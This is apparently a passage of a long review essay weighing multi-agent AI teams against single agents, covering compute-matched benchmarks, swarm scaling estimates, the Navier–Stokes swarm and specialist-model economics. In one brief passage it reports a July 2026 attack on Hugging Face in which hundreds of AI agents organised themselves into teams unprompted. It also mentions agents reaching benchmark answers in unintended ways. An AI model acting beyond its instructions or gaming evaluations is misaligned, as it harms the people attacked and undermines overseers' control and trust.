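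Such a collective could run in one company's data centres, with every member a copy of the same model. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued over whether one project or a whole economy would drive progress, and this collective would be both. Hanson's case against a runaway project relied on innovations spreading through trade and imitation, but a company would have much less need to trade if copies of its own model did most of the inventing.

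## Comparing one agent with a team at the same cost

A company that can run many copies of a model still has to decide whether they should work together. Ten agents use about ten times as much computation as one. The company could instead use that computation for ten separate attempts at a task, or for one agent that works ten times as long, so a team is worth forming only if it beats both. Many papers that report success with agent teams don't show this, because they compare a team with one agent making one attempt.

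### How much of a team's gain comes from extra attempts

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, reanalysed nine published studies of agent teams. In one of them, five copies of a model answered a question, read each other's answers and then answered again. Averaged over 14 pairings of a model with a test, one copy alone got 67.0% right, a majority vote among the five copies' first answers got 74.7%, and the team got 71.5% after discussion. The extra attempts added nearly eight points and the discussion then lost about three, leaving the team 4.5 points ahead of a single copy.

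The debate also cost more than the vote. Suppose $K$ agents debate for $T$ rounds, and in each new round every agent reads the others' latest answers. If $r$ is the answer's share of the tokens in one attempt, the debate uses as many tokens as

$$k = KT + (T-1)\,K(K-1)\,r$$

separate attempts. With five agents, two rounds and answers as long as the questions ($r = \tfrac{1}{2}$), this comes to 10 + 10 = 20. The fair opponent for such a debate is a vote over twenty attempts.

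Across the nine studies, teams beat a single attempt in 123 of the comparisons that also included an opponent with several attempts. In 53 of these, the team had no lead over the opponent with several attempts. Against opponents that could sample repeatedly or had a matched budget, teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proposes that teamwork has gained nothing if a lone agent does at least as well with no more computation, and that a win counts in the team's favour only if the opponent had at least as much computation as the team.

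If every agent has the same prompt and no access to the outside world, then mathematically their messages can't contain any information about the answer that wasn't already in the prompt. This is a reason to expect little from debates of this kind. Discussion may still help a model use that information better, but so may thinking for longer or trying again.

### Three agents that share what they learn

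An agent that runs programs or plays a game discovers things its teammates don't know. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether sharing these discoveries helps. It used ARC-AGI-3, a set of grid-based puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules, the goal and what each control does. The agents were copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6. A single copy solves fewer than 1% of the games. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra do far better, but teamwork can add little to a model that already wins nearly every game.

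The agents had no manager and no assigned roles. Each one declared an approach that no teammate had claimed, and posted its results, including failures, to a shared log. The agents' prompt instructions were to adopt a teammate's approach only when it was clearly better, and even then to keep one variation of their own.

Park and colleagues compared two success rates. Team@k is the rate for $k$ agents that communicate, and best@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ agents succeeds when all work alone. If a lone agent solved a game in $s$ of $n$ trials, then

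$$\text{best@}k = 1 - \binom{n-s}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

The fraction is the share of all possible groups of $k$ trials that contain no success. On a game called FT09, the lone agent succeeded in 6 of 64 trials, so

$$\text{best@}3 = 1 - \frac{58 \times 57 \times 56}{64 \times 63 \times 62} \approx 25.9\%.$$

Communicating teams of three solved the same game in 90% of 20 trials.

Across all 25 public games, teams of three solved 4.6%, compared with 1.4% for the best of three lone agents. Teams of five solved 8.0%, compared with 2.2% for the best of five. Matching the team of three would take about 13 lone agents, and matching the team of five would take about 33.

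These averages depend on very few games. Teams of five solved only four of the 25, and FT09 and another game, LP85, account for about 87% of their lead. The LP85 result is still striking, because no lone agent solved it in 64 trials and teams of five solved it 65% of the time. Zero successes in 64 trials is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4.6%. Even at that rate, at least one of five lone agents would succeed only about 21% of the time.

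Each agent was allowed the same number of game actions whether it worked alone or in a team, but the teams wrote nearly twice as many tokens as the same number of lone agents. The extra tokens don't explain the teams' lead, because matching the team of three with lone agents would have taken 3.8 times as many tokens as the team used, and matching the team of five would have taken 4.9 times as many.

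A single agent given five times the normal allowance of actions never finished the game SB26, which the team of five solved in 15% of trials, and it did far worse than the team on LP85. But when Park and colleagues divided one agent's normal allowance among five teammates, the team did worse than the single agent, because none of the five could explore enough to find anything worth sharing.

### Why passing on progress saves time

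Suppose a problem takes two steps. Agent A needs one hour for the first step and five for the second, while agent B needs four hours and then two. If they work apart, each finishes after six hours. If A posts its result after the first hour, B can start the second step at once, and the team finishes after three. In general, if $X_{ij}$ is the time agent $i$ needs for step $j$,

$$T_{\text{alone}} = \min_i \sum_j X_{ij}, \qquad T_{\text{team}} = \sum_j \min_i X_{ij}.$$

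In this model, a team finishes each step as soon as its quickest member does, whereas agents working separately finish early only if one of them is quick at every step. The team therefore never takes longer, and its advantage tends to grow with the number of steps. The model assumes that handing over work uses no extra resources and that agents keep searching in different directions. If ten agents copy each other until only two distinct approaches remain, they search about as fast as two agents.

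Park and colleagues saw this kind of relay in a packing problem, where agents wrote a program to fit shapes made of squares into the smallest possible rectangle. One agent proposed placing each piece where it touched the most neighbours, but its program was slow. A teammate rebuilt the method from the message, without reading the code, and made it fast enough to try every orientation of each piece. A third agent then counted contact with the rectangle's edges as well. The resulting program scored 0.945, against 0.883 for the best of 60 lone agents and 0.894 for the previous record. The 20 teams of three had as many agent-hours as the 60 lone agents. These scores compare only the best run of each kind, so they don't show how much a typical team gained.

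Longer tasks can follow the same pattern. A team of four GPT-5.6 Sol agents spent 96 hours shrinking a program that recognises handwritten digits with at least 99.4% accuracy. The team trailed four agents working alone for about the first hour, but its final program was 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 for the best lone agent and 2,461 for the best human solution.

All these tasks have a verifier, a test or scorer that agents can use as they work to compare solutions. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line jobs, the official test runs only after the agents have finished. For one job, which involves setting up a mailing list, the check available to agents covers subscribing, while the official test also covers unsubscribing and sending announcements. Teams of two completed 60.7% of the jobs, compared with 52.5% for a single agent. When two agents worked separately, 62.4% of the jobs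 were completed by at least one of them. That is only one or two jobs more than the team completed, and the separate agents had two chances at the final test, whereas the team had to leave a single result.

### Many small teams instead of one large one

*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that 100 agents did better as ten separate teams of ten, with only the best result kept, than as one large team. The 12 tasks included writing fast code for graphics chips, proving theorems and exploiting a known security flaw, and each task had a scorer that agents could call. Every agent was a copy of Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model, and worked for 12 hours.

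A simple model explains why this might work. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected best of $N$ separate attempts is

$$\mu + \sigma\, a(N),$$

where $a(N)$ is the expected maximum of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution. For one attempt it is 0, for ten it is about 1.54 and for a hundred about 2.51. Going from ten attempts to a hundred therefore adds less than one standard deviation. A developer may do better to spend the computation on making each attempt better.

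On Graph Node Classification, a machine-learning task with a maximum of 100 points, one agent scored 52.1 on average with a standard deviation of 11.8. A team of ten scored 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5. With 100 agents, the developer can expect

$$\text{100 lone agents: } 52.1 + 11.8 \times 2.51 \approx 81.7,$$

$$\text{ten teams of ten: } 79.0 + 8.5 \times 1.54 \approx 92.1.$$

Luck adds about 30 points for the lone agents and 13 for the teams, but the teams start from a much higher average. A single team of 100 would gain nothing from luck, because $a(1) = 0$. To beat ten small teams, its average score would have to be higher than the best of their scores.

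On the four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried a team of 100 agents, ten teams of ten beat it by 8% to 30%, and a team of 64 also beat it on all four. The larger teams may have done worse partly because their forum's index listed only the newest and unread posts. There were also only one to five runs at each size. Whether groups of hundreds or thousands can avoid this problem and how much time they save are separate questions.

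The ten teams of ten beat the 100 lone agents on 10 of 12 tasks, with scores 27% higher on average. The largest gain was on writing a difficult mathematical proof in a formal language, where the best lone agent scored 19.0 out of 100 and the best team scored 54.8. But Wang and colleagues had only ten or eleven teams per task, so the best team's score is close to a single observation. The averages are more reliable. On Graph Node Classification, for example, the uncertainty in the teams' average is about $8.5/\sqrt{10} \approx 2.7$ points, a tenth of their 27-point lead over lone agents.

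The model is only a rough guide. It correctly predicted whether teams or lone agents would win on 9 of the 12 tasks. On an advertising task, lone agents averaged 62.0 with a standard deviation of 17.9, so the model predicts that the best of 100 runs would score about 107, above the maximum of 100. Most of the variation on that task came from runs that failed badly, which increase the standard deviation but don't raise the best score.

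Communication accounts for part of the teams' gain. On Graph Node Classification, teams of ten averaged 79.0, while the best of ten lone agents scored 69.1 with the same number of agents and hours. Eight of the 12 tasks showed this pattern. Doubling one agent's session from 6 to 12 hours raised its average on Graph Node Classification only from 52.0 to 52.7, while splitting the same 12 hours evenly between two teammates raised the average by 5.4 points.

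Wang and colleagues also compared their teams with a much stronger model at equal dollar cost. Teams of Qwen3.8-27B beat five GPT-5.6 Sol agents on four of eight tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol had a high average score, but its results varied little between runs, so extra attempts added little.

### The 45% threshold

Office work rarely has a program that scores each draft. Kim and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks. They compared a lone agent with the independent, centralised, decentralised and hybrid team layouts in 260 combinations of model, layout and task. They held the average at 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial for both the lone agent and the teams, so each team member had fewer tokens to use. The table shows changes relative to the lone agent's success rate.

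| Task | Lone agent | Worst team layout | Best team layout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +9% |
| Command-line jobs | 34.4% | −19% | +2% |
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +81% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −15% | −2% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −39% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | +6% |

The centralised team's success rate at financial analysis was 63.1%, which was 80.8% higher in relative terms than a single agent's. Its agents could work at the same time, with one reading the regulatory news, another reading the company's filings and a third assessing its operations. Independent agents completed only 17.0% of the crafting tasks, 70% fewer than a single agent. To craft a stone wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves six blocks into place and crafts the wall. The centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another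 to check the inventory, which every agent could already see, and only the third agent did any necessary work.

Kim and colleagues fitted a formula to these results and concluded that extra agents stop paying once a lone agent succeeds about 45% of the time. In the formula, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

$$0.040 - 0.236\,P,$$

where $P$ is the lone agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations from the average. The effect is zero at $P \approx 0.17$, which corresponds to about 45%. This is plausible, since a team has less to gain when one agent already does well and it pays the cost of coordination regardless. Applied to the table, the rule correctly predicts whether the best layout gains or loses on five of the six tasks, with office work as the exception. But two of the three tasks below the threshold gained very little, so a low success rate is no promise of a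 large improvement.

The exact figure is not very reliable. The 95% confidence interval for the first number in the formula runs from −0.074 to 0.155, which alone could place the threshold anywhere from about a third of a standard deviation below the average to two thirds above it. When Kim and colleagues accounted for all 260 results coming from only six sets of tasks, the second number was no longer statistically significant either. The direct effect of the lone agent's success rate remained significant, and they count it as support for the threshold, but by itself it shows only that systems do better on tasks that one agent finds easy.

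The formula also fits the data only modestly. Its cross-validated $R^2$ is 0.373, so it accounts for about 37% of the variation in results it wasn't fitted to. A much simpler version that uses only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360. The full formula is better at ranking arrangements than at predicting scores. It picks the best of the five arrangements in 87% of held-out cases, compared with 20% for random guessing.

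Kim and colleagues' figures for error amplification have a similar weakness. They report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams only 4.4 times, because an orchestrator can catch mistakes before they reach the final answer. These figures are estimates, based on the agents' transcripts, of the extra work that coordination failures cause, not of how many more tasks a team gets wrong. Independent teams failed 63.0% of the time on average and lone agents 53.4%, a ratio of about 1.2. For centralised teams the ratio was almost exactly 1.

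Whether the two budgets match depends on which tokens are counted. The single agent and the centralised team had nearly the same average success rate, 46.6% and 46.3%, but the single agent had about three times as many successes per token. The team must therefore have used about three times as many tokens in total, even though both used the same number of reasoning tokens.

### Two tests that teams failed

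*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) tested the 45% rule with customers who reveal information gradually and change their minds, which Kim and colleagues' tasks didn't include. The study followed a plan registered in advance. A language model played customers of an airline, a shop and a telephone company in about 7,950 conversations. The team had an orchestrator that talked to the customer, an agent that used the database and an adviser on company policy. All three shared one limit on output tokens, which Yang and Shi based on how many the lone agent used.

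The team did worse than the lone agent in 12 of the 13 pairings of a model and a business that passed the checks, and tied in the other. On average it scored 28 percentage points lower. In the two pairings where the 45% rule predicts a gain, it scored 13 and 22 points lower. With no token limit, the team at best matched the lone agent, and only by using 5.5 times as many tokens as the lone agent typically did. The main reason for having the extra agents was to reduce wrongful changes to the database, but they did not measurably do so.

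Some of this was due to flaws in the particular team. The orchestrator planned without seeing the specifications of the database tools, and the database agent followed exactly only about a quarter of the orchestrator's instructions to change records. Yang and Shi had built a fix but didn't rerun the full experiment with it. They also found that when they replaced the model that played the customer, the team won by 10 points instead of tying. The result is good evidence against using an ordinary team for customer service without testing it, but weaker evidence that no team could do the job.

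Dylan, Brennan and colleagues (2026), in *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen*, let a team develop useful roles before comparing it with a lone agent. The team's planner, executor and critic were all the same small model with seven billion parameters. A program repeatedly rewrote the prompt for each role and kept what worked. It had the same total number of model calls for improving the team's prompts as for improving the lone agent's. The team succeeded at 103 of 134 simulated household tasks and the lone agent at 101. Only the team succeeded at nine of the tasks, and only the lone agent at seven, a difference well within chance.

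The equal budget applied only to improving the prompts, and in use the team made 1.8 times as many calls per task as the lone agent. The team's planner and critic contributed almost nothing, and the program left both of their improved prompts empty. On a simulated shopping site, the team scored 0.185 and the lone agent 0.245, though that difference could also be chance. A small model may be too weak to plan or criticise better than it acts, so the result is weak evidence about teams of stronger models.

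### Why the results conflict

Differences between tasks explain some of the disagreement. Financial research divides into parts that agents can do at the same time, while each step in crafting depends on the one before. Many tasks lie in between, and *Local Work, Global Progress* (Ilin and Richtárik, 2026) gives a theory of when separate work on parts of such a task improves the whole. Suppose two agents each plan routes for some of the robots in a warehouse. Each may find a shortcut through the same doorway. Either shortcut alone improves the plan, but together they cause a collision. The paper's method shows each agent how its changes would affect the other's robots, and a coordinator accepts only changes that improve the whole plan.

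With this method, teams of three found collision-free routes in every run and produced better plans than one agent that controlled all the robots. Without the information about one another's robots, the same teams rarely avoided collisions. The team spends more in total, so Ilin and Richtárik don't claim that the method saves money.

But Park and colleagues' games don't divide neatly into parts, and their teams still won. A verifier seems to matter more than divisibility when agents can build on each other's progress. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi models a discussion in which, in every round, each wrong agent becomes right with probability $c$ and each right agent becomes wrong with probability $m$. Accuracy then moves towards

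$$p^* = \frac{c}{c + m}.$$

If $c$ is 30% and $m$ is 20%, the group drifts towards 60%, and agents that start above 60% get worse by talking. If a verifier lets agents reject most bad advice, so that $m$ falls to 5%, the figure rises to about 86%. Teamwork may well do harm above some level of ability, but that level should depend on how easily agents can recognise a good answer, rather than being fixed at 45%.

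The third difference is the size of the budget. In Park and colleagues' games, lone agents led until each agent had written about 400,000 tokens. Kim and colleagues' teams had an average of only 4,800 reasoning tokens each. With that budget, Park and colleagues' teams would probably have lost too. Yang and Shi's customer-service team had all three disadvantages, because a conversation happens in order, the score comes only at the end and the budget was small.

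These differences also help explain why an orchestrator seems useful in one study and harmful in another. Kim and colleagues' independent teams joined the agents' answers together without voting on them or checking them. Centralised teams, in which an orchestrator compared the answers, did clearly better, with an average success rate of 46.3%. Decentralised teams, whose members checked each other's work, did slightly better still, averaging 47.7%.

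Wang and colleagues' agents already had a scorer that checked every attempt, so a manager had little to add by checking their work. When a manager who assigned the work replaced the shared forum, the agents could no longer read each other's results and had to wait for instructions. On a task about tracing the source of groundwater pollution, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4, while teams without a manager averaged 76.5. But Wang and colleagues added the manager and removed the forum at the same time, so a manager might have done much less damage if the agents had still been able to read each other's posts.

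## Estimating what hundreds or thousands of agents add

Wang and colleagues got better results from ten teams of ten agents than from one team of 100, but some companies now run swarms of thousands. A swarm could reach the same result sooner than one agent, or reach results that one agent never would. A swarm's success doesn't show either unless somebody has also tried the problem with fewer agents.

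Let $p_N(t)$ be the probability that $N$ agents solve a problem within time $t$. The swarm only saves time if a single agent catches up in the end, so that $p_1(t') \ge p_N(t)$ for some longer time $t'$. It adds ability if

$$p_N(t) > \lim_{t' \to \infty} p_1(t').$$

Suppose ten agents solve 80% of a set of problems in a day. If one agent takes a week to reach 80%, the other nine saved six days. If one agent levels off at 60% however long it runs, the group has added 20 percentage points of ability. The tester can't run the lone agent forever, but has to run it until its score stops rising. The lone agent should also be able to keep notes and start again when it gets stuck, or the test will mostly measure the size of its context window.

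### The cost of finishing sooner

Economists have long studied how much sooner a job gets done when more people work on it. They use a parameter, $\lambda$, which they call the "stepping on toes" parameter because extra workers get in each other's way. Compared with one agent working alone,

$$\text{speed-up} = N^{\lambda}, \qquad \text{total work} = N \times \frac{1}{N^{\lambda}} = N^{1-\lambda}.$$

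If $\lambda$ is 1, a hundred agents finish a job in a hundredth of the time one agent would take, and use the same number of agent-hours. If $\lambda$ is 0, they finish no sooner than one agent would, and the work of 99 of them is wasted. Most jobs are in between.

| Agents | $\lambda$ | Speed-up | Total work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.5 | 10 times | 10 times |
| 100 | 0.7 | 25 times | 4 times |
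| 10,000 | 0.5 | 100 times | 100 times |
| 10,000 | 0.7 | 631 times | 16 times |

Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, estimates that $\lambda$ is between 0.5 and 0.7 for swarms of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. At those values, halving the time a job takes requires roughly three to four times as many agents. Ord says his range is close to economists' estimates for human teams.

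The similarity to human teams is a little surprising, because copies of a model should be easier to coordinate than people. They can start with the same knowledge and immediately share code and experiment records. But they also tend to make the same mistakes. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), the economist Phil Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

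The formula assumes that $\lambda$ is the same for every group size, so going from 5,000 agents to 10,000 helps as much, in proportion, as going from one to two. This is a strong assumption, so an estimate based on a few dozen agents could be far too optimistic for a few thousand.

### What Anthropic found with up to 100 agents

Anthropic tested groups of agents of different sizes for the system card of Claude Opus 5.5, the report it published with the model in September 2026. Understanding AI reports that going from one agent to ten brought the largest improvement, and adding more brought much smaller gains. When every group had two hours, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30. With more time, the groups of 10 and 30 caught up.

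So going from 10 agents to 100 mostly saved time. If Ord's range applied here, 10 agents would need between 6 and 10 hours to match what 100 did in two, and would use 63 to 100 agent-hours instead of 200. A company that could wait four to eight hours longer would save at least half the cost.

The step from one agent to ten is harder to interpret because the smaller groups that caught up still had at least ten members. In Park and colleagues' puzzle games, teams of five sometimes finished a game that a lone agent never finished, even when it had extra moves. This is some evidence that small teams add ability.

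For an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported a modest gain from using multiple agents on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web. The best single-agent setup scored 83.7% and a multi-agent one scored 86.6%, with about a sixth fewer errors. Anthropic had corrected both scores after finding that the agents had reached some answers in unintended ways. It marked three of the single agent's answers wrong without rerunning the problems, but reran eleven problems for the multi-agent system, which got eight of them right again. This favours the multi-agent system, but by no more than a quarter of a percentage point.

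In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the futurist Ramez Naam draws a general conclusion from results like these. He agrees that more agents solve many problems faster, but he thinks they do little for harder problems. He distinguishes several kinds of diminishing returns. If output grows as the number of agents to the power 0.5, doubling output takes four times as many agents. At a power of 0.2 it takes 32 times as many, and at 0.1 it takes 1,024 times as many. With logarithmic returns, each tenfold increase in agents adds the same number of points, so if going from 10 agents to 100 adds five points, going from 100 to 1,000 adds another five. With weaker returns than that, each tenfold increase adds less than the one before. Naam thinks the clearest evidence on larger teams suggests that returns are logarithmic or weaker.

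He admits that there are few experiments and that the conclusion could change. Test scores also understate returns when a group is already close to full marks, because no group can score more than 100%. A flat curve at 95% could therefore reflect the limit of the test rather than the agents' ability. But this doesn't explain why Anthropic's smaller groups caught up with the larger ones.

### The Navier–Stokes swarm

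In September 2026, OpenAI announced that a swarm of agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Naam estimates that around 10,000 agents worked at the same time during the 88-hour run. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. Mathematicians have never known whether a smooth flow always stays smooth or can "blow up", for example by reaching infinite speed at some point after a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for an answer.

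Genewein and colleagues describe OpenAI's result as a proof of blow-up for the forced problem, in which an outside force pushes on the fluid. The institute's problem statement allows such a force in an example of blow-up, so a result of this kind can in principle win the prize. The rules require that a solution be in print for two years and that mathematicians generally accept it, so OpenAI's result can't meet them before late 2028.

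Even if the proof is correct, it doesn't show how much the size of the swarm mattered, because OpenAI didn't repeat the work with fewer agents. According to Understanding AI, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he had no evidence the problem needed 10,000 agents, and that 1,000 might have done nearly as well. OpenAI hadn't tried it because running thousands of agents is so expensive.

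Ord's range gives a rough estimate of what more agents add, if it holds for a swarm of this size and for the unreleased model that OpenAI used. With 1,000 agents, the same work would have taken 12 to 18 days instead of less than four, at between a third and half of the cost. A single agent would have needed between one and six years. The calculation assumes that one agent would eventually finish the work, which nobody has tested.

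Brown gave most of the credit to the model, saying "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent." *Understanding AI* suggests he may have meant that a single copy would probably have found the proof if it had run for a very long time. Brown is in a good position to judge, but his estimate makes most sense as a claim about what the model was able to prove, and the swarm could still have saved years.

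### Training agents to cooperate

Until recently, developers mostly arranged cooperation between agents by hand. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* describes how they often wrote a fixed role for each agent into the software. It gives Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, as an example of a product in which one agent delegates parts of a job to others. In June 2025, Brown compared existing AIs to cavemen because each worked in isolation, without anything like a civilisation to draw on. He thought the usual methods of making them cooperate needed too much human guidance and wouldn't scale.

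OpenAI now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents. The models have tools for messaging each other, and the training encourages them to achieve objectives together. Brown called this cooperation "a very difficult thing to train". Earlier reasoning models had learned to work through problems alone, so messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning, and they tended to carry on by themselves. He attributed the improvement mainly to the models becoming more general and powerful, and didn't explain what else OpenAI had changed.

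The results can be impressive and alarming. In the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face, hundreds of OpenAI's agents formed teams and divided up the work without anyone telling them to. If training of this kind raised $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 0.7, a hundred agents would finish a job 2.5 times as fast as they do now, so Ord's estimate may soon be out of date.

An informal test in the video game Minecraft shows how badly agents can still cooperate. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’* summarises a blog post by researchers at Y Combinator and Olam Labs, who gave 50 agents running on GPT-6.1 Sol three hours to build a thriving civilisation. Zombies killed many of the agents on the first night, though dying had little consequence for them. The group then abandoned many of its ambitious plans and became cautious and bureaucratic. Four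 agents spent 11 minutes appointing a "sole fertilizer operator" to put one piece of bone meal on one block of wheat. The researchers said they had seen similar behaviour in agents that write software.

This demonstration had no smaller group for comparison, so the failure may have come from the model's weakness at Minecraft rather than the number of agents. The researchers suggest that others try varying the size of the swarm.

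The researchers also had teams of GPT-6.1 Sol play against teams of Claude Opus 5.5. In Bed Wars, played with ten agents on each side, a faulty tool stopped the agents from breaking blocks. The GPT agents worked out what was wrong and told each other how to get around it, while several Claude agents concluded that breaking blocks was impossible. In Mindustry, a strategy game, the GPT teams won six of seven games. The researchers thought this was because the GPT agents acted like a hive, whereas the Claude agents had a leader and made decisions more democratically. But two equal teams would produce a result at least this lopsided in one seven-game series out of eight, and the teams ran on different models, so the way they organised themselves may have had little effect on the result.

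### When speed becomes ability

A swarm that only saves time can still do things a single agent can't if the work has a deadline. A forecast of tomorrow's flood, for example, is useless if it takes a week. Speed also leads to greater capability when people can use a result to build something better. The most important case is AI research, where a swarm's experiments on how to train models make the next model more capable, even though the swarm itself doesn't improve.

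The standard growth models for this use the same $\lambda$. In a common version, if $A$ is the quality of AI algorithms, $R$ is the amount of research effort and $\beta$ measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find,

$$\text{growth rate of } A \;\propto\; \frac{R^{\lambda}}{A^{\beta}}.$$

Once AI does all the research, algorithms that are twice as good let the same chips run twice as many researchers, so $R$ grows in proportion to $A$ and the growth rate is proportional to $A^{\lambda - \beta}$. Progress speeds up if $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$ and slows down if it is smaller. With a $\lambda$ of 0.6, twice as many researchers work about 1.5 times as fast. Each doubling of quality then arrives sooner than the last if it is 1.4 times as hard to achieve, but later if it is 1.6 times as hard.

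Forecasters often assume much better returns than Ord found. Naam cites an illustrative model by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson in which twice as many researchers write twice as many papers, so $\lambda$ is 1. A 2026 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues assumes that doubling effective research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast, so $\lambda$ is about 1.4. With a hundred times as much research labour, progress would be 100 times as fast in the first model and about 570 times as fast in the second, compared with 10 to 25 times in Ord's range.

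Naam also cites figures from OpenAI, where tokens used per researcher rose 124-fold while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. Taken at face value, that is an exponent of about 0.1. This probably understates the benefit, because experiments need chips as well as agents, and researchers may have used many of the tokens to improve each experiment.

Trammell makes a different objection, that the models assume enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. He imagines engineers trying to double a robot factory's productivity. However many of today's engineers join the project, they won't succeed in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, usually several times over. AI research has the same problem, since some computations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones. Running every possible experiment at once wouldn't avoid the delay.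 Even if each parameter were a single bit, a model with ten trillion parameters would have $2^{10\text{ trillion}}$ possible versions, far too many to store, let alone test.

He proposes that research also depends on "parallelization technology", the tools for dividing up work, coordinating it and combining the results. These tools limit how many researchers can be useful at any moment. If the limit rises at least as fast as the number of AI researchers, the usual forecast of an explosion in ability still holds. If it rises more slowly, but faster than technology in general, the explosion still happens, but later. If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate once without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

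Brown's expectations fit a limit of this kind. He doubts that swarms will make AI research a hundred times faster any time soon, but he doesn't rule out a threefold improvement. With Ord's range and no other limit, a threefold improvement would take 5 to 9 times the research effort, and a hundredfold one would take 720 to 10,000 times. Since companies can already run thousands of agents, Brown must expect something else to hold research back, such as waiting for experiments to finish. Understanding AI is more optimistic about $\lambda$, because teams seem to help most on long tasks where agents can check their progress, and much AI research involves such tasks.

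In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), Paul Christiano, a safety researcher on the OpenAI Foundation's board, expects much faster gains in ability within a year or two as AI automates AI research. He thinks this could soon lead to billions of agents that think much faster than people and outperform the best of them at almost everything. Naam's evidence is a weak reply to this because it concerns extra copies of today's models, and Christiano expects the models to improve as well. It is a much better reply to anyone who expects the same results from a billion copies of a current model.

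Trammell suggests an experiment that would help to show how much progress can come from adding agents alone. Researchers would give groups of increasing size the same problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and measure each group's progress over the same period. They could then see at what size the extra agents began to duplicate each other's work, and whether better coordination tools raised that number. Because every group would start from the same point, the experiment should help to separate the effect of crowding from the tendency of ideas to get harder to find as research advances.

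## Working out which architecture is cheaper and who will buy it

Most AI work is ordinary, such as sorting a company's emails or checking its invoices. If several systems can do the job well enough, the company will probably buy the cheapest. Which one is cheapest depends mainly on how often the company will use it.

### When a specialist pays for itself

A specialised system costs money to build and then saves money on each use. If $F$ is the cost of building it, $g$ the cost of one use of a general model and $s$ the cost of one use of the specialist, the specialist pays once the number of uses exceeds

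$$\frac{F}{g - s}.$$

Suppose, using invented figures, that a company spends $50,000 on a small model that sorts customers' emails. Each email costs 2 cents with a general model and 0.2 cents with the small one, so the company saves 1.8 cents per email and breaks even after about 2.8 million emails. A bank with a million emails a day would break even in three days, and a clinic with 200 a day would need 38 years.

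If the general model's price falls to 0.4 cents per email, a fifth of its earlier level, the break-even point rises ninefold to 25 million emails, because the saving depends on the gap between the two models' prices. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that specialised models may stay slightly cheaper even if frontier models become much cheaper. A slight difference wouldn't be enough for most buyers. If the specialist saved a hundredth of a cent per email, the company would need to process 500 million emails to recover its $50,000.

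The timing of a price cut also matters. With 500,000 emails a month, the company saves $9,000 a month at the old price and recovers its money in under six months. If the price falls after three months, it has recovered only $27,000 by then and needs another 23 months to recover the rest.

By then it may need a new specialist. Customers start writing about new products, and newer general models may sort emails better than the old specialist does. If each rebuild costs $R$ and lasts $T$ months, rebuilding pays only if the number of uses per month is greater than

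$$\frac{R}{T\,(g - s)}.$$

A yearly rebuild that costs $20,000 breaks even at about 93,000 emails a month at the old price and 833,000 at the new one. At 500,000 emails a month, the company could easily justify the rebuild before the price cut but not after it. A newer base model might also make the specialist cheaper to run, but it could save at most the 0.2 cents per email that the specialist costs now.

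Errors can matter more than any of these prices. If the small model misdirects one more email in every 200 than the general model, and each mistake costs $4 in employee time to fix, the mistakes add 2 cents per email and cancel the entire saving.

The right general model for this comparison is the cheapest one that does the job, and its price can fall quickly. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied prices and usage on Microsoft's Azure cloud and on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models. A 2026 version of the article reports that the price of intelligence has fallen roughly a thousandfold. But the average price customers pay has stayed fairly flat, according to Bay Area Science's *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, a summary of a talk on this research. Customers have been buying better models instead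 of saving the money. The median intelligence score of the models in use, weighted by tokens, rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025, according to the 2026 article as quoted in asator's blog post *LLMs werden radikal billiger*.

A company whose emails are no harder to sort than they were last year can take the lower price instead. Specialised models for easy language tasks may therefore have only a short time to earn back their cost, unless the company handles an enormous number of those tasks.

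### Why a few suppliers may train the general models

General models cost far more to build, but suppliers can spread that cost across all their users. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) calls this an economy of scale, since each extra use costs little once a supplier has paid for the training. The supplier with the most customers can therefore charge the least. A model that costs $1 billion to train adds $1,000 to the cost of each use if people use it a million times, but only 0.1 cents if they use it a trillion times.

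Breadth helps a supplier find those customers. The same model can edit a letter, plan a holiday and look for mistakes in a program, so people who want any of these things help to pay for its training. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* adds an effect on the price. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) assumes that a supplier who sells $t$ tokens from a model of quality $q$ can charge

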